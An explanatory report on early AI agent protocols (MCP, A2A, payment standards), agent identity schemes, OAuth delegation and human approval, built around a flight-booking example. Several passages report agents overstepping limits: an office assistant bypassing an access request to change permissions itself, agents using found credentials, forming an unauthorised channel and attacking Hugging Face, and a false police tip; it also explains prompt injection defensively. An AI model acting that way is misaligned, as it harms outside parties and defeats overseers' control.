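# Early standards for AI agent connection, identity and payment, and their lasting effect on human control

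## Agent protocols and the bodies that set them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools or buying things, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a program that produces text from patterns it learned in training) and software that carries out the actions the model selects. To do anything beyond its own machine, an agent has to exchange messages with systems that other people built, such as an airline's booking service or a bank. A protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of these messages. A protocol that many parties follow is a standard, and engineers call it a de facto standard if it spread without a formal body's approval.

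Since late 2024, a handful of companies and industry groups have written protocols for AI agents. Some connect an agent to tools, some connect agents to each other, and others deal with identity, permission and payment. These protocols affect human control because they determine what information accompanies an agent's request. For example, a bank can check a payment against a spending limit only if it receives the limit in a form it can read and has reason to trust.

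### One request, from search to payment

Suppose a traveller types "book me a flight under $400" into an assistant on her phone. She is the principal, the person the agent acts for. The airline and her bank are relying parties, which means each has to decide whether to accept the agent's requests.

The assistant first has to search for flights, probably through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in November 2024. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) distinguishes three parts. The host is the AI application, here the assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, data or ready-made prompts, and the airline might run one. The client is the component inside the host that maintains the connection to a server, and a host normally has one client for each server. Many developers loosely use "client" to mean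 the whole application.

The exchange runs as follows:

1. The client asks the airline's server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the format that a call must follow.
3. The host passes the list to the language model, which picks a tool, say a flight search.
4. The client sends the server a message with the method `tools/call`, the name of the tool and its arguments: departure city, destination, date, maximum price 400.
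5. The server runs the search and returns the results, and the host adds them to the model's conversation. To book, the model picks another tool and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older general format for asking a remote program to run a named function. Client and server used to open each connection with a handshake, in which they agreed on a version and on what each could do. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake. Each request now carries that information and identifies the calling software, so any machine in a large service can answer it.

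The number 400 appears only as a search argument. The model put it there, and could leave it out of the booking call without breaking any rule of the protocol. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that a tool's description is enough for an agent to invoke the tool, but gives no assurance that the call is authorised or safe in context. The host application therefore has to provide that assurance. If the assistant stops to show the traveller the fare and a "confirm" button, it does so because its maker added that step.

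MCP has little direct competition. Before it, each AI company had its own way of attaching tools, so connecting ten assistants to the same hundred tools required a thousand connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each tool needs only one implementation, or 110 in all. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google followed. The main alternative is to use no agent protocol and have the agent run command-line programs or click through an airline's website in a browser as a person would.

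The assistant may also hand the job to another agent, such as one that a travel agency runs. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers this case. The agency publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. The assistant reads the card and sends a message, and the agency's agent opens a task, a unit of work whose status both sides can follow. The task may take a long time, and the agency's agent can report progress or pause to ask for more information before returning a result, here an itinerary. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), presents it as an advantage that agents delegate tasks this way "without a human brokering the handoff". The AAIF, an industry group, now hosts both MCP and A2A.

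Under A2A, an agent publishes its capabilities but does not have to reveal its plans, tools or prompts, a design that Xiong and colleagues call opaque execution. Companies like this because they can cooperate without exposing how their products work. But the traveller's assistant cannot see how the agency's agent settled on a fare, and Xiong and colleagues warn that this opacity makes verification and assigning liability more difficult. The traveller's $400 limit reaches the agency as words in a message, or as a data field whose meaning the two sides have to agree on.

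IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, released in March 2025, was A2A's closest competitor until it merged into A2A that August. A2A version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed Agent Cards, which let readers verify cryptographically who issued a card.

The airline will still want to know whose agent this is and what it may do. For this, developers mostly reuse existing web standards. OAuth lets a user grant an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. The service issues a token, a piece of data that the application presents with each request. The token carries scopes, which are short labels such as "create bookings". OpenID Connect adds a signed statement about who logged in. MCP started without authorisation rules and later adopted OAuth, and A2A supports both OAuth-style tokens and OpenID Connect. A scope usually names a kind of action and has no place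 for a price, so the airline could receive a valid token without learning about the $400.

Newer proposals change who gives permission. One of them, ID-JAG, lets a company's login system vouch for an employee's agent to outside software. The Agentic AI Foundation, in the summary of an article on the method, advertises "no per-user consent required". If the traveller books through her employer's assistant, she may never see a consent screen, because an administrator has decided for everyone. Other projects, such as AGNTCY and AI Catalog, deal with an earlier step, how agents find each other.

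Payment is the most crowded layer. Google wrote the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google Cloud and PayPal are using to extend A2A into shopping. Google also backs the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers shopping up to checkout. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants distinguish recognised shopping agents from other automated traffic. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, started x402, which attaches a payment to an ordinary web request. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which has the same initials, ACP, as IBM's old protocol.

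In AP2, the traveller's limit can become a field in a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The merchant and the bank can both check the mandate. The AAIF argues that UCP, AP2, x402 and A2A each serve different parts of a purchase and do not replace one another. That describes their designs fairly, but the foundation hosts one of the four and has reason to stress how well they fit together.

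### Dates and adoption

The main events so far:

- November 2024: Anthropic releases MCP.
- April 2025: Google launches A2A. In June it hands the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.
- December 2025: The Linux Foundation announces the AAIF. Anthropic contributes MCP, the payments company Block contributes an agent program called goose, and OpenAI contributes AGENTS.md, a convention for giving instructions to coding agents.
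- February 2026: The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, launches its AI Agent Standards Initiative.
- March 2026: A2A reaches version 1.0.
- July 2026: MCP's maintainers publish the largest revision since its launch.
- August 2026: A2A moves into the AAIF.
- September 2026: The AAIF opens the first official certification exam for MCP.

A2A already belonged to the Linux Foundation when it moved in August from the general portfolio to the agent-specific foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The move changed less than the headlines implied, but it did put the two most prominent agent protocols in the same foundation.

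MCP has spread quickly by every available count, but the counts measure different things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that the same work identified more than 70,000 potential servers, and that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), in its founding announcement, reported more than 10,000 published servers. Neither total shows how many servers anyone uses. Stein found download data for only 3,854 servers, and a download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool.

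Stein sorted tools into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent, such as sending an email or a payment). Within those limits, and with downloads standing in for use, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein also detected the help of AI coding tools in 62% of the new servers of February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so agents now help write many of the connectors that other agents use.

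According to the AAIF's own later figures, relayed in ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026), monthly downloads of the best-supported MCP software kits were approaching 500 million by September 2026, and ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January. The growth in tool calls is the better sign of real use, since automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, but the scale of that use is unknown without the January count.

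There is no comparable measure of traffic for A2A. The AAIF counts more than 150 organisations that back it, but backing takes a company little effort. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and agents inside individual apps, and the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support it. The AAIF told Axios that its own membership had grown from fewer than 40 to more than 250 since December 2025. The founding announcement names 49 members, so the growth is somewhat smaller than that.

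### Who writes the rules

Bucknall and colleagues use Biddle's classification, which sorts standards bodies into three kinds. Governments recognise formal standards development organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Consortia are led by industry and have no such recognition. A "single promoter" is one company that writes a specification and persuades others to use it, as Anthropic did with MCP during its first year.

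These are the main bodies whose work touches agents:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) looks after the internet's basic protocols and OAuth. Bucknall and colleagues class it as a consortium, because governments have no formal role in it.
- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets web standards. Its community groups discuss agent protocols, including WebMCP, with which a website can offer tools directly to an agent in the browser.
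- The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect and has taken up the identity of agents.
- The FIDO Alliance wrote the standards behind passkeys, the password-free logins on phones and laptops. Its methods matter wherever a service wants proof that a person, and not her software, approved something.
- The ITU, a United Nations agency, has begun to develop standards specifically for AI agents.
- Ecma International, best known for the standard behind JavaScript, has a committee on a protocol for natural-language exchanges with agents.
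- The AAIF hosts MCP and A2A, and ranks its corporate members as platinum, gold or silver.

Nobody has to follow what these bodies publish on agents. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of such protocols to soft power and network effects, in which a standard becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Whoever controls the specification then has considerable power over everyone who builds on it, without any formal authority. Formal standardisation was still far behind in early 2026. Schlenoff, who holds a standardisation post in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, told the American National Standards Institute's 2026 Innovation Summit that agents did not yet have any consensus standards, which a body approves through an open process among the affected parties. MCP and A2A had by then spread without that approval.

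NIST fits none of the three kinds, and its initiative does not write a protocol. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative involves helping industry develop agent standards and the United States lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also gives a national aim, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST invited public comment on agent security until 9 March 2026 and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April.

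This work now appears under both old and new names. NIST had already dropped the word "safety" from some of its names: the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the AI Safety Consortium became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports. At the end of September 2026, President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). CAISI, which had launched the agent initiative, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's old topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework", NIST's main guidance on the subject.

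The new term has spread beyond NIST. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extends it to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but exempts legal language and historical records. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. In American government documents since the change, "super intelligence" means what "AI" meant before, so it also covers an assistant that books flights.

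Agents already act through protocols that a few companies wrote in under two years, and more businesses build on them every month. The choices these protocols make about identity, authority, payment and records may affect how much control people keep over agents in the long run. If they do, it also matters who makes those choices, and whether changing them now would do more for human control than changing them later.

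## What an agent's identity is tied to

When the traveller's booking request reaches the airline, the airline can tell that software sent it, and perhaps little else. Anything more it learns depends on the agent's identity, which consists of an identifier (a name or number) and a binding (evidence that connects the identifier to something outside the message, such as a running program or a company). With both, a relying party such as the airline can recognise the same agent on a later visit and distinguish it from other agents and from people.

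People often confuse identity with four related things:

- Authentication is the check that an agent has a right to the identifier it presents. Usually the agent passes by signing a message with a secret key that only the identifier's holder should have.
- Authorisation determines what the agent may do.
- Reputation is what others remember about an identifier's past conduct.
- Proof of personhood shows that a human being is present or stands behind an account, often without revealing which one.

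A sign-in can establish who is asking, but not what an agent is allowed to do on that person's behalf. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

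### What the identifier can point to

Whoever issues an identifier has to decide what it refers to. In the traveller's case, it could refer to at least five things: the running copy of the assistant, the language model inside it, the company that developed the assistant, the organisation that operates it, or the traveller herself. Developer and operator are often the same company, but her employer could also operate an assistant that someone else developed. The choice matters most after the agent causes harm, for example by booking forty seats instead of one.

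| The identifier points to | What the airline can do afterwards | Where this falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | Refuse its credential, ask the operator to stop it and request its logs | The process may have ended before anyone noticed |
| Model | Warn others who use the same model and ask its developer to look for a flaw | Thousands of unrelated operators may use the model, and the airline cannot check from outside which model is running |
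| Developer | Report the defect and press for a fix | The developer may have no control over copies that others run |
| Operator | Contact it, block all its agents or bring a claim | A block also hits the operator's other users |
| Principal | Cancel the seats, bill her or suspend her account | She may have done nothing wrong, and the airline learns who she is |

Two papers by Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and his co-authors explain what such identifiers are for. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) begins with problems that arise when nobody can look up facts about an AI system. A user may be unable to verify a safety certification, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. The paper proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, with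 information attached that other parties can look up. It compares this to an aircraft ID, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. An ID of this kind starts in the first row of the table and can serve as an index to the other four. The paper considers IDs most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, such as in making payments or contacting people.

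*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes IDs as part of a wider agent infrastructure, meaning the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they deal with their surroundings. This infrastructure serves to attribute actions and properties to agents, users or others, to shape interactions, and to detect and remedy harm. For attribution, the paper distinguishes identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or organisation with legal standing, from certification, which gives assurance about some property of the agent, such as how it behaves. An issuer can attach both to an agent's ID.

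Both papers reason that training an agent to behave well does not determine how it will interact with strangers' agents and services, and that people have less reason to misuse an agent if its actions can be traced to them. Both are conceptual, and neither measures whether IDs deter misuse or speed up investigations.

Recent incidents give the argument some support. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counts roughly 30 disclosures between July and October 2026 of unauthorised actions by agents during training or testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. About half affected an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. If the agents had carried an identifier tied to their operator,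 a victim could have called the right company on the day it noticed something odd.

That would have worked only if the agents had presented the identifier. During the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for the site and shared them with each other, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. When a site accepts a stolen login, it records the login owner's name, regardless of any ID the agent has elsewhere.

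### Three ways to present an identity

The first approach comes from data centres, where thousands of programs call one another and engineers do not want to give each one a password. They call such a program a workload. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of specifications for giving workloads names they can prove, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the concept paper on which NIST sought comments this spring, list the pair as one way to identify agents. It works as follows:

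1. An administrator registers a rule: any program with certain properties, such as a given software image and user account, receives a given name within the organisation's own domain.
2. On each machine, a SPIRE component proves to a central server which machine it is on.
3. When the agent starts, it asks this component for an identity. It needs no password to do so.
4. The component asks the operating system which program is calling and compares its properties with the rules.
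5. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate that contains its name, along with a secret key.
6. The agent presents the certificate to another service, which checks that the organisation's server signed it.

The identity therefore depends on which program is running and where, and a stolen certificate soon expires. But the name is useful only to parties that trust the organisation's server, and the airline has no reason to trust the server of every company whose agents visit it.

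WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF project, deals with requests that pass through several systems. In its drafts, a workload receives a token containing its name and a public key, and uses the matching private key to prove that the token is its own, so someone who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* still counts WIMSE among the emerging standards, but treats SPIFFE and OAuth as ready for use inside companies.

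Web Bot Auth is meant for parties that have no prior relationship. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, promoted it in 2025, and the IETF set up a working group for it. The operator of an agent creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website. The agent adds three headers to each request. One gives the location of the key file, another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and when the signature starts and stops being valid, and the third contains the signature. The receiving site fetches the file and uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the secret key matching the one published on that domain. The site can then admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or refuse it.

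Before this, websites identified automated visitors mainly by a line of text that any program can copy, or by a network address, which changes whenever the operator moves its machines. A signature is much harder to fake, but it identifies only the operator. The airline would learn which company runs the traveller's assistant, but not who the traveller is, which model the assistant uses or which of perhaps a million running copies sent the request. A valid signature is also no evidence that the operator is honest, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key.

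An A2A Agent Card, by contrast, identifies the agent that receives work. The travel agency fills in its agent's name, version, skills and address, the organisation that provides the agent and the login methods it accepts. Software converts the card into a canonical form, in which the same content always produces the same text, and signs that text. The traveller's assistant downloads the card, converts it in the same way and checks the signature against the agency's public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the agent has the listed skills, or that the program answering at that address is the one the agency intended. The A2A specification makes signing optional.

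A single booking could involve all of these. The assistant would have a SPIFFE name inside its operator's data centre, check the agency's card before handing over the job, and sign its requests to the airline with Web Bot Auth. The airline would still not have the traveller's name or her $400 limit. Other schemes, such as payment companies' "Know Your Agent" checks and blockchain registries, are meant to supply the missing information or work without a central issuer.

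### Copies, new models, helpers and borrowed passwords

All of the approaches assume that an agent is one thing that stays the same for a while. Kantara, a digital identity organisation, set out to extend its framework of identity risks to AI agents and found that it needed a separate one. Biometric Update reports that agents have no fixed physical location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and can multiply by cloning.

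If an operator makes a thousand copies of an agent and they share one key, they share one identity. An airline cannot tell which of them booked forty seats, so it has to block all of them or none. SPIFFE gives each copy its own certificate, but copies that match the same rule normally receive the same name. Giving each instance its own ID, as Chan et al. propose, would distinguish the copies, but it would also create a thousand identifiers that may never appear twice. The most useful level of identification depends on the question. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised channel among themselves in July, and around 700 of those took part in the attack. Hugging Face needed to know only that the agents were OpenAI's, but investigators studying why some 500 agents stayed out of the attack needed to tell the instances apart.

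A change of model causes the reverse problem, since one identifier may then cover a very different agent. If the assistant's developer replaces the language model, its SPIFFE name and Web Bot Auth key can stay the same, and the Agent Card changes only if someone edits it. Kantara calls the result "identity drift", meaning that the agent's capabilities change while its trust and authorisation levels do not. Tying the identity to the model would prevent this, but every routine update would then create a new identity with no history. Booth and colleagues leave the matter open in their concept paper, asking whether the data attached to an identity should be fixed or should depend on the task.

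A reasonable answer is to let different facts about an agent expire at different times. The operator owes the airline for the forty seats whichever model made the mistake, so the agent's link to its operator should remain when the model is replaced. A safety certificate based on tests of the old model should expire at that point.

Agents also start other agents. According to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, an agent may run for minutes, act for several principals within a single task and pass work to subagents whose permissions derive from its own. If a subagent uses its parent's credential, the two appear as one agent in the logs. If it has its own identity but no link to the parent, nobody can tell who is answerable for it. A subagent therefore needs both its own identity and a link to its parent, and that link has to reach the service at the end of the chain.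 *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on an access-control vendor's website, describes a common problem. When agent A calls agent B and B calls service C, the service receives B's credential but not the original user's intent or the limits the user set. Delegation tokens, which carry authority from one agent to the next, are one attempt to fix this.

The most common hard case may be the simplest one, in which the owner gives the agent her password. The agent then has no identity in the sense defined above, because nothing distinguishes it from her. The airline authenticates the agent and believes that the owner is at the keyboard. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, rules this option out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), because it also gives the agent access to everything its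 owner can reach.

Thakker's own rule depends on whom the work is for. An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, acts under its own identity with permissions for that job. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

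Inside a company, an administrator can impose that rule. Consumers are harder to help, because the bank or shop has little or no control over which agents its customers use and may struggle to tell an agent from a human. NIST points out that shared credentials undermine non-repudiation, the assurance that someone who took an action cannot later deny it. In a dispute over the forty seats, the traveller could truthfully say that she never booked them, even though the airline's records would show that she did. The FIDO Alliance is looking at agent authenticators that could be bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

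### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 consists largely of questions. What information does an agent's identity need to include? Should it depend on specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how would anyone enforce that? How should organisations issue, update and revoke an agent's keys? The paper limited the first round of work to agents inside companies and left external agents from untrusted sources, and so the airline's problem, for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) notes that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

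On 27 October 2026, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which contains ten principles that cover both company and consumer use. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses them into these requirements:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
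- That identity leads back to whoever launched the agent.
- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People come in when the stakes rise.
- What the agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident trail records the agent's actions, and the agent cannot alter it.

The first two tenets settle some of the hard cases, at least on paper. They rule out borrowed passwords and require a path from a helper back to a person or organisation. The fifth deals with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. If a fixed rule outside the model decides on access, a hidden instruction may cause the model to request more access, but the rule will still block it. The tenets also work in combination. NIST's example is the "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into using its privileges for the wrong party. Stopping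 it requires sound delegation, minimal access, separate policy and deterministic access decisions together. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Its August post describes some of the gaps. Besides discussing consumer agents, NIST says that transaction tokens, which pass the context of an authorisation down a chain of people and agents, are still in development, and that there may be no standards for how often and in what form an agent should ask its user for approval.

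NIST plans to close the gaps through demonstrations at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), in both company and consumer settings. These will lead to a practice guide in its SP 1800 series, with example implementations, architectures, build details and lessons from laboratory work. The guide may take a while, since NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still says that public comments will help shape the draft project description. The guide will also use commercially available technology, so it can show companies how to combine existing products but won't provide capabilities those products lack.

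### The privacy objection

If websites and governments required an identity from every agent, people who act through agents would lose some anonymity. A person can now compare prices or read about an illness without giving her name. If her agent did this for her and had to present an identifier tied to her, sites could use it to combine their records. From 2007, South Korea similarly required large websites to verify the identity of users who posted comments. Its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, a year after hackers took personal data on about 35 million users from one large operator.

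An identity requirement can also shut people out. In 2023, engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask for a signed statement about a visitor's device and software. Critics, including the browser maker Mozilla, warned that sites would use it to turn away unusual browsers, and Google abandoned the proposal within months. Agent identifiers could similarly let a shop admit the assistants of a few large companies and refuse one built by a hobbyist, without evidence that it had misbehaved.

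One reply is to ask for identity only where the stakes justify it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that IDs make most sense for payments and for contact with people. The traveller's bank already knows her name, so she loses little privacy if a payment is tied to her identity. Reading a public web page would need no identifier.

Another reply is to identify only the operator, not the principal, as Web Bot Auth does. The company that runs the assistant keeps the traveller's name and discloses it only for a good reason, such as a court order. That protects her from the airline but not from the company, which sees everything she does through the assistant. It also fails for people who run an agent on their own computer, since they are both operator and principal.

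Economists have studied a third possibility, in which people can change their names for free. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this in a large population where people meet at random. They proved that no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment until they have a reputation. The hobbyist's agent would be such a newcomer, so some suspicion of it would be rational even if the shop had nothing against small operators.

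Their solution is a free pseudonym that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary uses encryption to issue each person one pseudonym for a given setting, and cannot tell afterwards who holds which. If agents carried these pseudonyms, a shop could permanently block a bad agent without learning whose it is. This would not help the airline recover the cost of forty seats, because the airline needs someone to bill. A requirement for agent identity must therefore specify which remedy it is for, and the case for attaching a legal name is strong only where the remedy is compensation or prosecution.

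Strict rules could also backfire. NIST warns that in consumer settings the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep giving agents their passwords. If sites turn away agents that identify themselves and admit whatever looks like a person, users will have a reason to make their agents look like people.

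## Delegated authority and human approval

An airline that knows whose agent it is dealing with must still find out what the traveller allowed that agent to do. This is harder when her assistant hands the job to the travel agency's agent. Delegation is the passing of limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. For now it mostly relies on OAuth, which engineers designed for ordinary apps years before language models were connected to booking systems.

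### From the traveller to her assistant, and on to the agency

Suppose the traveller has an account with the airline. Her assistant gets access to it as follows:

1. The assistant sends her to the airline's login page with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. She logs in there and approves or refuses the list.
3. The airline's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, returns a one-time code, and the assistant trades the code for an access token.
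4. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The airline checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scopes cover the action.

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, unless a newer extension ties the token to a secret key, as WIMSE does.

According to WorkOS, a vendor of login software, MCP also requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, which stops a malicious server from obtaining a token intended for another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) also lists incremental consent, which lets the assistant start with permission to search and request permission to book later, when it needs it. But authorisation is optional in MCP, according to IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), so a server's developer can leave all of it out.

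The agency's agent could simply reuse the assistant's token. The airline would then see only the assistant, and the agency would hold every permission the assistant had. MCP forbids a similar shortcut, in which a server uses its client's token at another service. The usual remedy is token exchange, an IETF standard from 2020. The agency's agent gives the authorisation server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token, which can name everyone involved:

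```
sub:    the traveller
act:    the travel agency's agent
          act: the assistant
scope:  create bookings
exp:    14:52
```

The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority is in use, and the actor (`act`) is the agent now using it. The inner `act` is the agent that held the authority before. Under the standard, the airline bases its decision only on the traveller and the current agent. It can see the assistant in the chain but should not refuse the booking for that reason.

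AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives a fuller example, in which an engineer's agents request permission to restart a payment service. The sample token names the engineer, two agents, the task and the one service they may restart. It expires 30 minutes after the agent's request. AGNTCY calls the token illustrative and does not issue such tokens yet.

Authority should also shrink at each hop. The assistant should have no permission that the traveller lacks, and the agency's agent should have none that the assistant lacks. If the assistant may search, book and cancel, the agency's agent should perhaps get only the right to book. With token exchange, an agent can ask for fewer scopes, but the authorisation server decides which to grant. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, build the rule into the token. Any holder can add a restriction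 such as "one seat only", and the cryptography prevents later holders from removing it. The restriction still protects the traveller only if the airline's software can interpret it.

A token's authority ends when it expires or when the traveller revokes it, usually in her account settings, but revocation can be slow to take effect. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, because asking the issuer about every request would take too long. If tokens last an hour, the traveller could withdraw permission at 14:05 and the assistant could still book a seat at 14:50. The token exchange standard also doesn't require tokens derived from a revoked token to be cancelled, so she might cut off her assistant and leave the agency's agent with a working token. Short lifetimes limit the damage but mean more renewals. AGNTCY's software checks its policy at every call, so an administrator's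 change can take effect at the next call.

### Acting as the user, or on her behalf

The token exchange standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates the traveller, its token names only her, and the airline cannot tell the agent from her. Under delegation, the token names both the traveller and the agent acting on her behalf. Impersonation is like using the borrowed password, except that the token can still have narrow scopes and an expiry time.

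If the airline can see both the traveller's name and the agent's, it can allow people to book forty seats and agents no more than four. It can also block a faulty agent without closing the traveller's account. Impersonation has practical advantages too. It works with older services that ignore the actor field, and a shop that can't recognise agents can't charge them more or turn them away.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to make visible delegation work across organisations. They add two tokens to the ID token that OpenID Connect already provides for the user. One describes the agent, and the other, a delegation token, refers to both the user and the agent and states what the agent may do and under what conditions. A relying party can then check who the user is, which agent it is dealing with and what authority the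 user has delegated to that agent.

They also want users to be able to state limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into formal access rules that people can inspect. "Under $400" could become a maximum-price field. The translation can introduce errors, for instance over whether $400 includes the baggage fee. Someone has to check the resulting rule, and the traveller may understand it no better than a list of scopes.

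### Answerable, asked beforehand, able to stop

Calls for a "human in the loop" conflate at least three roles. The traveller may have to answer for the booking, be asked before the agent books, or be able to stop the job and withdraw permission. She can have any of these roles without the others. An executive may answer for thousands of agent actions that nobody asked her about, while an employee who clicks "approve" may have no way to undo the result. The worst position is to be answerable but unable to refuse or stop anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a machine she barely controlled.

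MCP and A2A support each role to a different degree:

| Role | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | No dedicated field; a token can identify the user if the server uses OAuth | The Agent Card can name the organisation behind the agent; the user appears only if a token identifies her |
| Asked beforehand | Recommended for tool calls; a server can also put a question to the user | A standard pause, which each agent uses according to its own rules |
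| Able to stop or revoke | The user can decline a server's question; revoking access depends on the token system | A cancel request, which may fail; no rules for revoking an approval |

According to the overview of MCP's 2025 specification, a host must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The detailed rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) are weaker. Under them, there SHOULD always be a person who can deny a tool call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. In standards language, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. The rules also leave the form of user interaction open.

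Elicitation, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) introduced in June 2025, lets the server ask. Since the revision of July 2026 it has worked like this:

1. The assistant calls the airline's booking tool.
2. The airline's server replies that it needs input, and includes a question and a short form: "Confirm this fare of $389?"
3. The assistant shows the question to the traveller and makes clear that it comes from the airline.
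4. She accepts, declines or closes the window, which counts as a cancellation.
5. The assistant repeats the original call and attaches her response.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a client that supports the feature MUST identify the server that is asking and offer clear ways to decline and cancel. Support is voluntary, though. If the assistant's developer leaves it out, the airline cannot ask the user to confirm and must either book without confirmation or refuse.

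The "accept" in step 5 also comes from the assistant's software, and the message doesn't prove that a person clicked. A second mode gives better evidence by sending the traveller to the server's own web page, where she can log in and approve directly. The client must get her consent before opening the page. An airline that wants proof of a human decision has good reason to prefer this mode, although it makes checkout longer.

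The repeated call also carries a risk. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, the property that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. If the airline's software reserves a seat before it asks, the second call could reserve another.

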